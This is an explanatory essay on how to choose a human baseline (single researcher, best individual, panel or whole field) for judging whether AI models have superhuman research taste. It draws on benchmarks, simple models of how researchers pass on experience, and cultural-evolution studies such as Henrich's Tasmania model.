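# One researcher or a whole field: which human baseline to use for AI research judgment

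## Research taste and the human baselines it can be measured against

Research taste is the ability to judge, before anyone has done the work, which research ideas or experiments are worth pursuing. A doctoral student uses it to choose a thesis topic, and a laboratory head uses it to decide which of five proposed experiments gets the week's machine time. Editors, referees and grant panels apply it to other people's ideas. AI developers now train and test language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on the same task. This has started a dispute over how good the models could become and whom they would have to surpass for their judgment to count as superhuman.

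If a company trains a model on the outcomes of a hundred thousand research projects, the model's training data covers a few thousand times as many projects as a mid-career chemist who has run a few dozen. But when both judge a new proposal, the chemist draws on more than her own projects. She trained under a supervisor who had run dozens more, she reads papers, she hears from colleagues which reactions never work in practice, and her discipline had rejected most of the hopeless ideas before she arrived. A funder could also consult the best chemist in the country, ask twelve chemists, or look at what chemistry as a whole has done with similar ideas. The model might do better than one of these comparators and worse than another.

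### What the term covers and why it matters

Definitions differ at the edges. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, count proposing ideas as part of taste along with judging them, and they tie both to long-term impact. They define the impact of a paper p as the citations it can expect, summed over all the years after publication:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

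Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t, and E is the expected value. A model's capability as a judge is the probability that, given two papers from the same field and period, it picks the one with the larger I. Its capability as a proposer is the average I of the ideas it generates when given an existing paper to build on. Neither measure includes a human baseline, so showing that a model is better than humans requires specifying which humans to compare it with.

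Other authors also use the term for interpreting results and deciding to abandon an approach. All the definitions include judging ideas in advance, and the argument about data volume concerns that part.

Taste matters for automating AI research because experiments still require expensive computing power, or compute, even when the labour of running them becomes cheap. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, warns that progress requires compute-heavy experiments, so past some point it may be impossible to go faster without more compute. But a laboratory with a fixed stock of machines can still get better at choosing experiments. Suppose it can run 100 experiments a month. If better selection raises the share that teach it something useful from one in twenty to one in five, it learns twenty useful things a month instead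 of five.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, separates the effects of coding automation and research taste. Automating coding lets a project implement experiments faster, while better taste raises the value of each experiment. Further gains in coding matter less as compute becomes the constraint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own work, describes a similar shift. Once Claude can run the experiments, people still have to decide which ones to run, and the company sees humans as having an advantage there "for now". Taste also matters because a team that picks a poor direction at the start can waste much of its time and resources, as Baig, Joren and Benton note in *TASTE*, a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.

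*TastyBench*, another test of research taste, quotes the scenario forecast *AI 2027* as calling it important to forecast experiment selection "above the human range". The phrase doesn't specify whether that range ends at the best single researcher or at the best that many researchers manage together.

### The data-volume argument

The case for expecting AI to pass that range often starts from quantity. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

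1. People acquire research taste from experience of how research ideas turned out.
2. Developers can train a model on the results of far more research than one scientist meets in a career.
3. A model gains enough from each recorded result for the difference in quantity to tell.
4. The right human comparator is one scientist with the experience of one career.
5. Therefore a model trained on enough research will judge research ideas better than any human.

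It is generally agreed that research taste comes largely from experience. Researchers find out whether they chose a good problem only after months or years, so even a busy researcher gets few lessons in choosing problems, and a source of many more looks valuable. Tong and colleagues drew their training data from 2.1 million papers, which they used to build 720,341 pairs for a model to compare. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 2.1 million papers would need nearly ninety years of full-time work. It is less clear whether a model learns enough from written results. A paper contains less than its authors learned in the laboratory and seldom mentions failed attempts, and a sense of what is promising becomes outdated as the field advances.

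The premise at issue is that the human baseline is a single researcher's career. This is easy to miss because "experience" sounds like something that one person has. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance by one step, a single expert might take part in 10 of them. A model trained on all 1,000 would have 100 times the expert's experience only if the expert learned nothing from the other 990.

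The model has no lead in experience over the field as a whole, because the field ran all 1,000 experiments. The model might still judge better than the field, because no person or committee keeps a thousand results in mind at once. But that argument would depend on how well the model combines what the field already knows, rather than on its having seen more experiments.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. The premises compare the model with one scientist, presumably a typical one, but the conclusion is about "any human". An exceptional researcher who learns more from fewer projects could still have better judgment than a model that has surpassed the typical scientist.

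### Four baselines

A baseline is the human performance or experience to which an AI system is compared. The debate over research taste involves four baselines, each with an everyday equivalent.

The one-career baseline is what a single researcher experiences or achieves. An estate agent who has sold houses for thirty years may have handled a thousand sales. We make a one-career comparison when we say that a price-estimating program trained on every sale in the country draws on far more sales than she does.

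The best-individual baseline is the strongest single researcher in a stated group. In chess, a program would meet this baseline for a club by beating the club's champion, not just its average member. A national champion is a stronger opponent than a village champion, so a claim to have met the baseline means little unless it names the group. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses this baseline when it defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" partly by research taste that matches the top human researcher's.

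The panel baseline is the pooled judgment of a stated number of researchers, whether they vote, average their scores or talk until they agree. Anyone who claims to beat a panel has to say how many people were in it. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and separately 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, to rate the same set of ideas in management research. Each idea received about three ratings from the editors' group and about twenty-one from the junior group, so "the panel" in that study can mean either of two pools, which differ in seniority and greatly in size.

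The field baseline is what a whole research community has learned, selected or solved. For example, it took many generations of bakers, rather than any single one, to work out yeast, flour, kneading and oven temperature. They copied what worked and dropped what didn't, and a beginner's cookbook contains the result. If a program is claimed to know more about bread than bakers do, it has to be compared with that entire craft.

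### Whose experience, and whose performance

People who disagree about baselines are sometimes answering different questions. Some are asking whose experience to count, so they compare inputs: how many projects, results and second-hand lessons inform each side's judgment. Others are asking whose performance the AI must beat, so they compare outputs by looking at who picks the better proposal more often.

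A model could train on more research than any scientist in history has read and still choose worse experiments, if it learns little from each example. Similarly, a driver with forty years on the road may handle a car worse than a twenty-five-year-old rally driver. The data-volume argument is that a model trained on more results than one career contains will have better judgment than any human. This depends on an assumption about how much judgment models and humans each gain from a given amount of experience, which can't be determined by counting projects.

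One can therefore consistently choose different baselines for inputs and outputs. Someone might hold that a scientist draws on much of what her field has learned, so the model has no great lead in experience, and also that a company should use the model if it picks better experiments than any scientist on the staff. The relevant output baseline depends on who makes the decision now. If a committee allocates the compute, the company would want to know whether the model beats the committee. The input baseline matters for predicting whether more training data will bring a model up to the output baseline.

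### How a model learns from text and from labels

A model's experience of research also differs in kind from a scientist's because of how the model is trained. A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often billions of them. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. The text includes papers, textbooks and online arguments about failed experiments, so pretraining already gives a model some ability to discuss which ideas look promising, though nobody at this stage has marked the ideas as good or bad.

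Developers can add the marks by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples with the answers attached. Gong and colleagues used a very simple form of it. They reduced published social science articles to short pitches containing the research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, the results and the author and journal names. They labeled each pitch with the tier of the journal that had published the article, on a four-step scale from "exceptional" to "limited". Their training set for management had 4,479 labeled pitches.

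The model assigns a probability to each label, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The penalty is 1.39 if the model gave the correct label 25 percent, the equivalent of a blind guess among four, and 0.22 if it gave 80 percent. As the algorithm lowers this penalty over thousands of pitches, the model learns which features of the text are associated with publication in better journals, without anyone having to write down what makes a good idea.

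Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict which of two papers has more citations. The model reads both titles and abstracts, then writes out its reasoning before answering. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and training makes the kind of reasoning that earned the reward more likely.

### Verdicts and outcomes

Journal tiers and citation counts measure how people received a piece of work, not whether its hypothesis was true. So a model "trained on the outcomes of a hundred thousand projects" might have learned how colleagues received the projects, or it might have learned what the experiments found. Tests of research taste differ in the same way, with some scoring a model against reception and others against experimental results.

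A verdict-scored test uses human judgments, such as journal tier, citations or expert preference, as its correct answers. *TASTE*, for example, shows a model pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answer is the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence, after discussing the proposals with a colleague. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's citation counts in successive windows of time.

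An outcome-scored test takes its correct answers from what happened, such as an experiment's result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025), a model reads detailed summaries of two competing ideas for reaching the same goal, which might be making a translation program more accurate, and predicts which idea will do better. The correct answer is the idea that wins more often when researchers run both on the same benchmarks. The test includes 35 ideas from unpublished projects, which could not have been in any model's training data.

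How a test is scored limits which baselines a model can be shown to beat. On a verdict-scored test, a perfect score means perfect agreement with the people who supplied the verdicts, so a model would lose marks for recognising merit they had missed. If the verdicts come from a field's own journals, the field scores 100 percent by construction. A model can then beat an individual or a panel at predicting the field's verdicts, but it cannot show better judgment than the field. On an outcome-scored test it can, because an experiment can contradict everyone's expectations. Outcome-scored tests cover a narrower range of judgments, though. Benchmarks can settle which of two methods works better, but not whether either was worth a year of someone's effort, which is a large part of what researchers mean by taste.

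Citations are a disputed baseline. Tong and colleagues treat them as a verdict that a community forms over years of use, and draw on David Hume's idea that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They pair papers from the same field and year to remove the most obvious distortions. Gong and colleagues object that citations also reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and that no reviewer can see them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They prefer journal placement because it records the gatekeeping decision itself. Both measures record human judgments, but citations probably carry somewhat more information about outcomes, because researchers have reason to build on methods that work for them, while editors must decide before most of that evidence exists.

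Some tests mix the two kinds of scoring by having a judge use the known outcome to reach a verdict. Anthropic took real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unproductive path, showed Claude models only the work from before that detour, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step, so the result still depends on an AI's judgment.

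## How much of a field's experience reaches one researcher

In the earlier example, a human expert takes part in only 10 of the 1,000 experiments. Many copies of an AI model could run all 1,000 between them, and if the developer trained the model on what every copy found, each copy would have the experience of all 1,000. Copies of a program can pass on what they learn by copying numbers, whereas people have to talk, write and read.

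Researchers learn a good deal from each other by talking, writing and reading. They learn less from a colleague's experiment than the colleague did, but people within one laboratory or a close research community probably share much of their experience.

In *You Can't Skip Exploration* (2025), an essay about how researchers choose experiments, Oliver Sourbut writes that AI's advantages in principle include sharing experience directly between copies and having far more total observations than any human expert. He also suggests that research organisations may be a better comparison than individuals, since an organisation can outlive its members and carry on their work. But he thinks people pass on research experience poorly, and that committees of experts are slow even when they outperform individuals.

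People who agree that some knowledge is lost when humans learn from one another can still expect very different things from AI, depending on how much they think is lost.

### A formula for effective experience

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration, not an established model of how scientists learn:

effective experience = d + s(F − d)

Here d is the number of experiments a researcher takes part in, and F is the number the whole field runs. The transmission rate, s, is the share of other people's experience that reaches her in usable form. She learns only from her own work if s is 0, and learns as much from everyone else's experiments as if she had run them herself if s is 1.

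Even a modest amount of learning from other people removes most of the lead held by a model that has learned from all of a field's experiments. With d = 10 and F = 1,000, a researcher with a transmission rate of 0 has an effective experience of 10, so the model leads by 100 to 1. At a rate of 0.1, her effective experience is 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109, and the lead falls to about 9 to 1. At a rate of 0.5, she has 505, and the lead is about 2 to 1.

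Under the formula, a model that learns from everything can't be ahead by more than a factor of 1/s, however large the field grows. If a field runs a million experiments and the researcher still takes part in only 10, a transmission rate of 0.1 gives her the equivalent of about 100,000 experiments, so the model's lead is about 10 to 1.

That ceiling depends on s staying the same as the field grows, which is doubtful because a person has limited time for reading and conversation. Suppose a researcher can take in 500 second-hand results for each step forward, and she learns a fifth as much from each as from an experiment of her own. She gets the equivalent of 100 experiments this way, plus her own 10. In a field of 1,000 experiments the model leads by 9 to 1, but in a field of 100,000 it leads by about 900 to 1. This limit on what one person can take in is probably the best argument for expecting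 a large AI lead in big fields. Review articles and rules of thumb partly make up for it, because they can condense the lesson of a hundred experiments into a sentence.

### What gets through

The transmission rate, s, is the fraction of other people's experiments a researcher hears about, multiplied by how much she learns from each one relative to one of her own. If she hears about 40 percent of them and learns a quarter as much from each as from her own, s is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

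The transfer rate also averages over near and distant colleagues. If a researcher's laboratory runs 100 of the field's 1,000 experiments, including 10 of her own, she might absorb 60 percent of the experience from her colleagues' 90 experiments and only 5 percent from the 900 run elsewhere. That gives her 10 + 54 + 45 = 109 experiments' worth of experience, the same total as a uniform rate of 0.1. So transfer within a laboratory can be high even if most of a field's experience never reaches a given member.

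This matters when the comparison is within one company. If the AI copies have learned only from the 100 experiments run in this laboratory, and the researcher has 64 experiments' worth of local experience, the copies' lead is about 1.6 to 1, before counting what she has learned from outside.

Researchers depend on other people's experience more for some decisions than for others. Someone who runs an experiment every week for thirty years gets about 1,500 lessons in designing experiments. If she starts one major project a year, she gets 30 lessons in choosing projects, some of them years after the choice. She has the least experience with large decisions, where a bad choice does the most harm, so she has to learn to choose projects largely from other people.

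Researchers get much of their field's experience from their supervisors. A student can guess which of two experiments her supervisor would run, then ask him and find out within a minute whether they agree, whereas running both might take months. If she also asks for his reasons, she learns something from the dozens of projects that inform his answer. But she is learning his opinion of the experiments rather than their results, so she may also pick up his mistakes.

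Papers reach more people but leave more out. If 100 of the field's 1,000 experiments succeed and researchers write up only those, a diligent reader can learn what a successful project looks like. But she will have trouble telling one apart from the 900 that looked promising and failed, which she needs to do to judge ideas in advance.

### The model has losses too

The 100-to-1 comparison assumes that the model learns from all of the field's experience. This is plausible if copies of the model run the experiments themselves and keep full logs. But a model trained on published papers gets that experience second-hand, as a human reader does.

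Sourbut observes that people usually learn more from doing research than from reading or talking about it, presumably because language carries only part of the experience. The same loss would affect a model trained on text. If papers gave the model 30 percent of what the experiments could have taught it, it would have the equivalent of 300 experiments. That is nearly three times as many as a researcher with a transmission rate of 0.1 has, but fewer than the 505 of a researcher whose rate is 0.5.

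Sourbut sees two ways to get more research experience into a model. Developers can collect what experts already know, for example from laboratory notes and interviews, though much of this knowledge is implicit and some is a trade secret. Or they can let the AI learn by doing, using sensors and manipulators attached to laboratory equipment, perhaps with an expert supervising it like a human trainee. Learning by doing costs more at the start but gives the model experience that nobody has written down.

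Experience in one field also does little to improve judgment in another. According to Sourbut, general habits such as open-mindedness carry over between fields, but a feel for which experiments will be informative comes from working in that particular field. A million experiments on training language models would barely improve someone's judgment in chemistry, so F has to mean the experiments in the field where the model will judge ideas.

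Even with equal access to the results, the model might learn less from each one. Sourbut notes that standard model training appears to need far more examples than people do, although the gap may be closing as models get larger. At a transmission rate of 0.1, a model would have no lead if it learned about 11 percent as much from each experiment as a human does. At a rate of 0.5, the break-even point is about 50 percent. A model that learned more from each experiment than people do could judge better than a scientist with the same amount of experience.

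*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a short argument that runaway growth in research taste is possible, uses the variation among people as evidence that taste could improve well beyond the human level. Human brains differ only slightly, yet researchers differ enormously in taste. If small differences between brains have such large effects, human taste is unlikely to be near any hard limit.

If that is right, the number of experiments matters less than what the learner does with them. However, outstanding researchers often trained with outstanding supervisors, so some of their advantage may come from receiving more of other people's experience. To the extent that it does, the spread in taste reflects access to that experience and is weaker evidence of how much a better brain could improve taste.

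### Against the whole field

The ratio against the field as a whole is 1 to 1 whatever the value of s, so the model's only advantage is that one learner has all the experience. That could still be a considerable advantage. Suppose an unusual temperature reading early in an experiment nearly always means that the experiment will fail, and that it appears in 1 experiment in 100. The field's 1,000 experiments then include ten such readings, most likely seen by ten different people, each of whom dismisses it as a fluke. A learner that has all ten cases can notice the pattern, but nobody in the field has seen enough of them to do so.

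A low transmission rate among humans makes this advantage larger, because if researchers regularly heard about each other's odd readings, someone would already have connected them. So s matters under the field baseline too, because it determines how much the field has failed to connect.

### Learning shared between copies

Developers already have a technical means of pooling experience between copies of a model. During training, they run copies on different examples at the same time. Each copy computes how its parameters should change based on its examples, and the developers average these changes and apply the result to every copy. They could in principle do the same with copies at work, so that each copy learned from the work of all the others.

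A million copies of a model working at human speed for one day accumulate about 2,700 years of experience in total. If each copy learned from all of it, the model would gain far more experience in a day than any person does in a career.

But a million days of experience gained in parallel are less useful than a million days in sequence. Researchers use Monday's result to decide what to try on Tuesday, and copies that all start on Monday can't use one another's results this way. They are also likely to repeat one another's work, because they started with the same parameters and tend to favor the same ideas.

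Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information overlapping observations contain. If n observations each have a correlation of ρ with every other, they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand observations are worth about 91 independent ones, and a million are worth about 100. Beyond a certain point, more copies doing similar things add almost nothing. The formula was built for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to learning research taste, but it shows how much a small overlap can reduce the value of extra observations.

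A developer can reduce the overlap by assigning different experiments to different copies. Human laboratories duplicate work too, partly because they don't publish their failures, so F overstates the independent experience of both people and AI copies. Which group duplicates more work is an open question. People differ more in training and equipment than copies of one model do, but copies are easier to coordinate.

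Experiments also cost more than conversations. Copies that talk to users gather experience as a by-product of work that someone is already paying for, but copies that do AI research need computing power for each experiment. Forethought's worry about compute applies here, because a shortage would limit how many experiments the copies could run and how much new experience they could learn from.

### Training a model to predict experiments

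A developer could use the existing experience to train a model directly on experimental results. The developer gives the model a description of an experiment, asks it to predict the result, and adjusts its parameters according to how far off the prediction was. After training on tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, the model might predict the results of new ones well enough to help choose among them.

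The choice rests on how much each experiment is likely to teach. If an experiment can only succeed or fail and the model gives success a probability of p, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An experiment with even odds of success yields 1 bit of information. One that the model expects to succeed with 98 percent probability yields about 0.14 bits, so a laboratory short of machine time might skip it. Information alone doesn't make an experiment worth running, since a coin toss also yields 1 bit. The laboratory also has to ask whether the result would change what it does next.

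Putting a person through the same training would be hard. At ten minutes per experiment, 20,000 predictions would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and few researchers would do it. A model can easily go through the same set, and its feedback comes from experimental outcomes rather than colleagues' opinions. A company's logs also contain thousands of abandoned runs that nobody has written up or will ever read. Almost none of what those runs show reaches other researchers, so a model has the most to gain over people by training on them.

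The method is weaker at the frontier, where choosing well matters most, because a model trained on past experiments predicts best when a new one resembles them. If the model is also overconfident, it will assign 98 percent probability to results that are really in doubt, and the laboratory will skip experiments that would have surprised its researchers. Occasionally running some experiments whose results the model predicts with near certainty would reveal this problem and use only modest compute.

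### Taste loses value as the field moves

The formula so far gives old and new experience equal weight. Sourbut compares research taste to capital, which loses value over time, because good intuitions become outdated as research advances, and researchers age or get distracted. He expects the loss to be slow in steady fields and very rapid in fast-moving ones such as AI.

We can describe this with a stock that shrinks by a fraction δ each year and grows by whatever new experience, a, the learner adds:

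next year's taste = (1 − δ) × this year's taste + a

Suppose δ is 0.2, so the stock loses a fifth of its value each year. A model frozen after training adds nothing, so after five years it keeps 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of its original stock. Gong and colleagues measured this kind of drop in a model trained on older editorial decisions. A learner that starts with 100 units and adds 20 a year stays at 100, because it also loses 20 a year.

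A frozen model can therefore lose its lead to a scientist who keeps working. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which the model starts with all 1,000 experiments and the scientist takes in enough new experience each year to keep her total constant.

| Transmission rate s | Scientist's effective experience | Model's lead at the start | Years until the lead is gone, δ = 0.2 | Years until the lead is gone, δ = 0.5 |
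|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 to 1 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 9 to 1 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 505 | 2 to 1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

In practice, developers retrain or replace their models, so few would stay frozen for ten years. Retraining on papers still leaves a delay, because the newest papers describe work that researchers did some time earlier, whereas a scientist can ask a colleague what happened last week. If the delay is two years, even the newest material has lost 36 percent of its value at δ = 0.2 and 75 percent at δ = 0.5.

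Counting only current experience need not remove most of the model's lead, because it reduces the scientist's total as well. If half of the field's experiments and half of hers are out of date, the ratio between the two totals stays the same. She gains only if her experience is more current than the model's. Suppose all 10 of her own experiments are still relevant, but only 200 of the field's 1,000 are. With a transmission rate of 0.1, she has 29 relevant experiments to the model's 200, so the lead falls from about 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

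A model whose copies run the current experiments avoids the publication delay. It might gather more up-to-date experience in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime, provided the developer can pay for the experiments. But if AI speeds up the field, taste will go out of date sooner. If taste loses a fifth of its value with each step forward, and the field goes from one step a year to five, a frozen model's taste falls to 33 percent of its original value after one year instead of five.

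### How one could measure the transmission rate

The values of 0.1 and 0.5 are only examples. Sourbut describes how poorly people pass on research experience but doesn't measure it, and the 100-to-1 comparison leaves it out.

An experiment could measure part of the transmission rate. Some researchers, chosen at random, would run ten experiments of a certain type, while the rest would read reports of such experiments run by colleagues. Everyone would then predict the results of new experiments of the same type. If reading forty reports improved predictions as much as running ten experiments, each report would be worth a quarter of a first-hand experiment. A survey could then estimate what share of the field's experiments a researcher hears about. If that share were 40 percent, the transmission rate would be 0.1 (0.4 × 0.25).

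If laboratories often try things that have already failed elsewhere, that would be another clue, because it would suggest that researchers aren't hearing about each other's failures. To count these cases, investigators would need access to unpublished logs and would have to exclude deliberate replications.

Developers could run the same kind of test on a model by training one copy on the papers from a set of projects and another on the full logs, then comparing how well the two predict new results. The difference would show how much of the experience is missing from the papers, but not how much a human reader gets out of them, since a researcher who has worked at the bench can fill in some of what a paper leaves out.

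Any such study would have to treat small and large decisions separately. It might take a few weeks to test whether people can learn from reports which of two catalysts will work better. Testing whether they can learn which problem deserves five years of work would take at least five years, and by then some of what they had learned would be out of date.

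## How a field comes to know more than any of its members

A community can keep improving at something even if each member learns only a small part of what the others know. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that one population of BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo, used 32 medicinal plants, but no single person knew all of them.

No chemist knows every reaction that chemists have made to work, and the stock of working reactions keeps growing as individual chemists retire. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. Learners copy what others found, improve it and pass it on, so knowledge grows over generations, and a field can end up with methods that none of its members could have invented alone.

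### How knowledge accumulates and gets lost

Suppose a chemist has spent ten years developing a recipe for growing crystals. A new student copies it and grows equally good crystals within a month. Students in other laboratories want a recipe too, so they ask whoever grows the best crystals. This selective copying spreads good recipes even if nobody works out why they are good.

Suppose somebody forgets a flask overnight and finds larger crystals in the morning. Most such accidents ruin the batch and nobody copies them, but other people copy this one. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that much of the improvement in technology comes from people selectively copying lucky errors and occasional experiments. He builds on work from the 1980s by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who described how copying skilled people, combined with errors in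 learning, can raise the skill of a whole population.

People also combine what they have copied. A laboratory that knows 10 techniques can try 45 different pairs of them. Two laboratories that know the same 10 techniques have only those 45 pairs between them. If they have no techniques in common, they have 190 pairs, including 100 that neither could have tried alone because they combine a technique from each laboratory.

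Copying also loses things. The chemist may always rinse his flasks with acid and never think to mention it, so his student's crystals come out smaller, and her students' smaller still. If each handover preserves 90 percent of a method, about 35 percent is left after ten, compared with about 90 percent if each preserves 99 percent. In a computer simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, learning from others took hold under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 percent accurate. When the simulated population started out with little learning from others, copying had to be almost perfect for it to take hold.

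How accurately people learn from others depends partly on what they can see. In an experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players who could see the full combination of resources used to make an item reproduced it easily, while players who saw only part of the combination had to guess the rest. Readers of a research paper, too, often see only part of how the work was done and must infer what is missing.

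Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich combine these processes in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016). According to *Animal and human innovation*, they criticise the idea that innovations come from unusually inventive individuals or require an understanding of causes. On the collective-brain account, new ideas arise as members of a population exchange and recombine what they know. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three influences on how well this works: sociality (how many people there are and how well they are connected), the fidelity of transmission, and the variety of ideas in circulation. In a research field, conferences improve the connections, detailed protocols improve fidelity, and rival schools of thought supply variety. But these influences can work against one another, because people in constant contact tend to adopt the same methods.

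### Henrich's equation

Henrich's model describes when copying improves a skill and when it wears the skill down. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. The average skill, z̄, then changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α is the typical shortfall in copying, so most learners end up about α below the person they copied. β is the spread of their results, which is large if learners make very different guesses and mistakes. ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant from the Gumbel distribution, the curve Henrich uses for learners' results. The curve has a long upper tail, so a few learners do exceptionally well.

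To derive Henrich's equation, let m be the most common skill level in one generation. The average on this curve is m + 0.577β, and the best of N learners has an expected skill of m + β(0.577 + ln N). The next generation copies that person, so its most common skill level is α below the best learner's, and its average is 0.577β above that level. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives the equation.

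Skill neither grows nor decays when the two parts of the equation cancel out, which happens at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α/β = 7, this is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. Each has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the person she copied. Among all 616, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one succeeds in a given generation, and these gains are just large enough to make up for the losses in other generations.

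Harder skills need many more learners. The table shows the break-even population for four skills and how fast average skill changes with 4,000 learners and with 1,000.

| α/β | Break-even number of learners | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.5β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

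If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the skill in the third row starts to decay while the easier ones continue to improve. Because of the logarithm, each additional person helps less than the one before. Doubling the number of learners adds about 0.69β per generation, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, a more recent modelling study, also found logarithmic growth when everyone could learn from everyone else.

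Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" included knowledge, so the equation could in principle cover research taste. Taste probably has a high α, since a supervisor who chooses good problems often can't explain how. By this reasoning, a small field could keep its laboratory techniques but lose its sense of which problems are worth working on.

But the equation assumes that learners can tell who is best. This is easy enough with crystals, but it may take decades to learn who chose good research problems. In the meantime, students go by reputation and citations, so they may copy someone who was merely lucky or well connected. Selective copying therefore probably improves a field's taste more slowly than its techniques.

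### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon after.

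The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact, and from this Henrich estimated that perhaps 800 of them would be learning any particular skill. According to the equation, 800 learners can maintain only skills with α/β below about 7.3. Isolation could therefore have made the Tasmanians lose their most difficult crafts while they kept improving simpler ones, and their stone tools did become somewhat finer.

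Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If that is right, they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

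Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people copy the most skilled people. In small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and if everyone copied only a parent, population size would make no difference. They found eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, such as environmental risk. Only two found that population size mattered.

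Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people typically learn from their parents first and then switch to someone better if they see one. Henrich's original paper had allowed for this. If people do a proportion p of their learning from the best person and the rest from their parents, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. With p = 0.2, skill changes a fifth as fast, but the break-even population is still 616. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues add that a census is the wrong measure of N, because people also learn from neighbouring groups.

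The evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding societies, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that population size matters much less in models of cumulative culture when complexity is defined differently.

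Tasmania is therefore weak support for the equation. But the objection about parents matters less for science, because students choose their supervisors and can read the best work in their field wherever it was done. A field's N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much smaller than the number with a degree in the subject.

### Do larger groups do better?

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. Players in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen could make a simple item, an arrowhead, or a complex one, a fishing net, and could learn from one another's work. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving both. There were roughly a dozen groups of each size. At the end, nobody was making the fishing net in eight of the pairs, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen.

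Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse than one would expect from their size. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player alone would have an 80 percent chance of making only the simple item. If group members were independent, the chance that nobody in a group made the complex item would be 0.8 raised to the power of the group's size, or 64 percent for a pair, 41 percent for a group of four, 17 percent for eight and 3 percent for sixteen. The actual results didn't differ significantly from these figures.

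So the larger groups kept the complex skill mainly because they were more likely to include someone who had it. The typical member may have been no better, since the share of players who made the complex item rose with group size, but not by a statistically significant amount. Similarly, a large field can be much more capable than a small one even if its average researcher has no better judgment.

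In another experiment, larger groups brought no improvement. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes. Some worked in chains of eight generations, in which each student looked at planes by one, two or four people from the previous generation, then made one. Others worked alone and made eight planes in a row.

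When participants had one plane to learn from, average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres between the first generation and the eighth. It rose by 0.22 metres with two planes and fell by 0.23 metres with four, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The students who worked alone gained 1.38 metres, though they had far more practice.

The larger groups had more variety, and their best early planes flew further. But the students copied less accurately when they had more planes to look at, and Fay and colleagues suggest that the extra planes overloaded their working memory. The students had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, whereas players in the 2013 game could pick the best example and ignore the others.

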